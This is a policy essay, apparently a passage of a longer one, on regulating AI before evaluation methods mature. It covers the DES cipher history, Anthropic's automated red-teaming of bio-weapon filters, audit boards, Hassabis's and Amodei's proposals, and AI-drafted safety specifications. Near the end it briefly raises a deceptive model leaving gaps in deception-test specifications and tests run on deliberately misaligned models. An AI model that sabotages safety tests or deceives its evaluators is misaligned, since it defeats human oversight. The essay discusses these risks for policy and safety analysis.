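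The standard's main fault was a secret key of only 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a wealthy attacker could build a machine to try them all. The government reviewed the standard every five years but kept renewing it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days. The government adopted a replacement in 2001.

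The government gave academic researchers a common target by publishing the standard, and they learned a great deal about attacking ciphers from trying to break it. But the formal definitions grew mainly out of separate work on public-key encryption, and nobody has used them to prove that the old standard's replacement is secure. People trust the replacement because many capable attackers have failed to break it. If AI evaluation develops in the same way, useful standards could appear long before theorems that support them, and some of the most widely used standards might never have such a theorem. Even this may be optimistic for AI, because a cipher, unlike an AI model, is a short, fixed procedure that anyone can inspect completely.

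These histories make it hard to argue that binding rules must wait for mature methods. They do not prove that rules make methods mature, because disasters prompted many of the rules as well as the better tests, and these four fields are well known partly because their regulation eventually worked. Early rules helped most when they forced companies to produce evidence and gave an official the power to reject it. They contributed little to the randomised trial or the definition of secure encryption. If AI follows this pattern, rules could move evaluation towards the agreed practices that Apollo Research asked for, but would do much less to produce the blogger's theorem.

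### A target that preceded its method

Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale, without legal force. It hopes that the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" on its own staff (Anthropic, 2026). On 19 February 2026 it set a goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The goal was to develop an internal way to find jailbreaks of the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. This method had to at least match the combined abilities of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic called this a research problem, said it had moderate confidence of success, and gave itself until January 2027.

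Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. An automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days to do work that had taken weeks or months in the bounties.

This is an example of a target coming before its method, but a modest one. Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical approach in mind, and judged its own success. It has not yet published the fuller account it promises, and the comparison it reports covers only the biological filters. The company might also have built the system without a public goal, since it has its own reasons to want faster testing.

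Another of Anthropic's goals from the same day was to check samples of its training data systematically for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and to challenge its own arguments that the models are aligned. But it retired this goal in October. The data check had found no problems that existing reviews were missing, and the challenges had been less extensive than intended.

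A jailbreak either gets past a filter or it doesn't, so Anthropic could define success in February without knowing how to achieve it. It had no equally clear way to tell whether a model's training data or values were sound. The data check could find nothing because the data were clean or because the check was weak. A regulator that wants to set a target before the method exists should therefore choose one that an outsider can tell has been met. At least for now, that favours targets for safeguards over targets for a model's intentions.

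### The cost of acting early

Early standards can also do harm. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that standards for auditing AI are "actively harmful" when they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In one of their examples, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model, let it work with images, and then connected it to an image generator, all in less than a year. An audit standard written for the original product would not have covered much of what the later version could do.

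A standard can also become outdated while the model stays the same. In early 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which chained together instances of a language model to carry out plans with several steps. Manheim and colleagues say that nobody auditing the model internally had anticipated this. They add that a model that can write programs but poses no biological danger today might pose one once better biological design software is available to it.

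An official test also attracts effort that would otherwise go elsewhere. Companies train their models to pass it, auditors learn to administer it, and both then have a reason to defend it after better tests appear. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he doubts that anyone could specify a compulsory risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will produce one document for the law and another "for real".

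Lock-in is worst when a rule names a technique. One of Anthropic's security goals called for "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights. By October the company had built a prototype but dropped the term, because it suggested a narrower approach than the aim required. Anthropic could make that change by editing its website, whereas a legislature would have had to amend the statute. The 1938 drug law avoided the problem by requiring all reasonably applicable methods, although such wording gives a company more room to dispute what it must do.

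### The cost of delay

The case against waiting often relies on the speed of AI progress. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. Over t months it then grows by a factor of

2^(t/4)

so a twelve-month study spans three doublings, or a factor of eight. If the models in the study could handle tasks that take people two hours, the newest models at its end could handle tasks of sixteen hours. A regulator who waited for the results would learn about models that companies had largely stopped using.

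Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so the arithmetic doesn't show that the new models are eight times as dangerous. Time horizons provide little direct evidence of whether a novice could follow a model's advice in a laboratory, or whether a model would deceive its operators. The trend could also slow. And a study can remain useful after the models it used are replaced, if researchers learn from it how to run the next one faster.

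The doubling rate also counts against slow rule-making. At this rate, the 37 months that Europe's quality management standard took amount to more than nine doublings, or a factor of about 600. Over the usual five years between reviews of an international standard, the factor would exceed 32,000, though it is unwise to extrapolate the trend that far. A rule that fixes a particular test or score becomes outdated as quickly as a study does, while a duty to report break-ins stays relevant much longer.

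Whether waiting helps depends on a comparison that the doubling figure leaves out. Let D be the number of months in which models' task length doubles, and E the number in which the longest task that testers can measure reliably doubles. After t months the gap between them has changed by a factor of

2^(t/D − t/E)

With D at 4 and E at 12, the gap grows fourfold in a year. Waiting narrows it only if E is smaller than D, meaning that tests improve faster than models. That is not a safe assumption. METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, partly because its longest tasks were too short. Waiting alone changes neither D nor E, but a regulator can try to reduce E by requiring and funding better tests, or to increase D by slowing development.

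### Rules with revision built in

Early rules may go out of date, but waiting may leave the danger unaddressed. Lawmakers could compromise by acting early and scheduling revisions, most simply by setting a review date. In its proposal for American legislation, Anthropic recommends that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. The agency could also update the implementation guidance, subject to procedural and judicial limits on its discretion.

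The Data Encryption Standard shows why a review date alone is not enough. Officials held the reviews on schedule but repeatedly renewed a key length that critics had attacked from the start. By the time of the reviews, many organisations had bought equipment that used the standard, so replacing it was expensive. An expiry date would be stronger, since a test would lose its official status unless somebody made a fresh case for it. If nobody did, the rules could be left with a gap, so the expiring test should remain in force until a replacement is ready or the regulator explains why none is needed.

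Manheim and colleagues want a permanent audit standards board instead of a fixed text. The board would develop auditing methods and keep them up to date, as accounting boards do for company accounts. It would test finished models and also examine how developers build them and how seriously their staff take safety. Manheim and colleagues cite finance as evidence that auditors can have full access to a company without publishing its secrets. They also warn of problems seen in drug regulation, where companies have captured regulators and conflicting national rules have duplicated work and harmed patients.

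One proposal would directly improve evaluation methods. Before training a model, the developer would record what it expects the model to be able to do, and evaluators would later compare the forecast with the result. Even poor forecasts would be useful, because a series of them would show how far developers can be trusted to anticipate dangerous abilities. A regulator could require this immediately, though it would have to accept imperfect tests, and companies could make vague forecasts unless the rules specified their form.

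A standing board may still be slow, and it depends on somebody giving it power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluators alone can't change how companies behave. She thinks they need not only measurement standards but also a way to report failed checks to the people affected and a requirement that companies fix what the evaluators find.

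### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put forward a more specific design in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the new body.

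The proposal handles immature tests by making the rules binding in stages. At first, companies would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown its assessment to be "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before their developers could sell them in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, retire those on which every model scores near the top, and eventually write secret tests so that companies could not train for them. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

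This partly follows the argument for waiting, because rules become binding only after tests are proven. But the institution is set up first and is responsible for proving the tests, so the approach doesn't depend on the methods maturing unaided. Quarterly revision also suits the pace of the field. If task lengths double every four months, they grow by about 70% between quarterly updates and eightfold between annual ones.

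The weak point in Hassabis's proposal is the switch from voluntary to binding assessment. He does not say what evidence would show that the assessment is robust, who would decide, or what happens if nobody ever decides that it is. The companies that fund the body would benefit from a long voluntary period, and they could always argue for extending it by pointing to a flaw in the tests, because every test has some. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting the criteria in advance, such as how many deliberately dangerous models the tests must catch. They could also fix a date on which the assessment becomes binding unless the supervising agency gives reasons for a delay, or make it binding in stages, starting with the cyber tests.

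By September, Rubio-Licht reports, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

In an essay that June, Amodei worried that early policy was at least a year behind AI's progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, outlined legislation that would narrow this gap partly by slowing AI development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its principles: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, compulsory testing by government or licensed outsiders, evaluators embedded in every frontier company, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

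The principle on pace bears most directly on immature tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would have the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds, in training or before deployment, unless safety and security have improved to match. This rule would delay models, whereas the blogger wanted to delay frameworks until evaluations matured. Under the rule, a developer that wanted to move faster would have a strong commercial reason to pay for better safeguards and tests.

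The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) mentions a possible wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Under the assumed four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

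The effect of a pause depends on which tests fit into it. A year-long laboratory trial does not fit into 90 days, let alone 14. Most of Anthropic's old bug bounties, which ran for weeks or months, would also have taken longer than 14 days, but its automated system needs only one or two. Short waiting periods therefore favor fast tests, which is useful when those tests measure the right thing but risky when they replace slower tests that measure it better.

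The proposal still depends on measurement, since somebody has to decide when a model has reached a threshold and whether safety has improved enough. Alek Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This objection is strongest for loss of control and much weaker for the security of model weights. It would also be somewhat weaker if the law blocked a model whenever the evidence was inconclusive, but it is not clear that Amodei intends this.

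Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but says that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, which contained none of them. Anthropic has promised to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided against one. The framework, if published, should show how Anthropic would measure whether safety is keeping up.

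A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. If nobody can write those regulations until the tests mature, as supporters of waiting argue, the pause lasts until then, and if the field "will never finish", as the blogger later wrote, it could be permanent. Supporters of waiting may not expect this result, though Sanders and Casar may be content with it. Someone who wants development to resume would need the bill to say how complete the regulations must be.

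### Specifications drafted by AI models

As a shortcut, the blogger also suggests having AI models write the missing specifications. A developer or researcher would give a model a narrow task, rules for writing the specification and a list of properties that the result must have. The specification should cover every relevant area, use a formal language, and state each constraint so that a test could show it to be false. The blogger hypothesizes that current models could produce candidates faster than a human committee. The first trial would cover a single threat category, and the blogger concedes that it could go "very right or very wrong" depending on how well people specify the task.

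The post contains no results. Anthropic's red-teaming system comes closest to supporting evidence, since it shows that automation can speed up part of safety testing. But it is much easier to verify that a jailbreak works than that a definition of harm is good. A specification can be precise and consistent but still wrong. For example, a model could define a dangerous biological answer as one that contains a complete protocol. Software could apply that definition flawlessly and still pass an assistant that gave the protocol in ten separate pieces.

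Finding someone to check the drafts is therefore the harder problem. Proof-checking software can confirm that a conclusion follows from a specification's definitions, but not that the definitions describe the danger people care about. Subject experts have to judge that, and they are scarce. Using another AI model to review drafts would save their time, but AI judges are not yet reliable enough to replace them, and a reviewer trained on similar data might miss the same errors as the drafter. A deceptive model drafting a specification for deception tests would also have a reason to leave a gap in it.

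Experiments could catch some bad draft specifications. Anthropic already tests its alignment assessments on models it has deliberately made misaligned. Researchers could apply a draft specification to similar models and reject it if any of them passed. Other teams could be paid to build a dangerous model that satisfies every clause. These tests would expose faults that somebody thought to look for, but they would not show that the specification was complete, just as a search for new threats cannot show that the list of threats is complete.

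Faster drafting would also save less time than the blogger hopes. If drafting takes a quarter of a two-year standards process, a model that drafted instantly would still leave eighteen months of review, negotiation and approval. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained about reopened disputes and unequal resources, and a quicker first draft would resolve neither. AI drafting looks more useful for the detailed specifications beneath a standard, which experts can check a few items at a time. Even there, the blogger expects the first formal specification to need a second version within two years.
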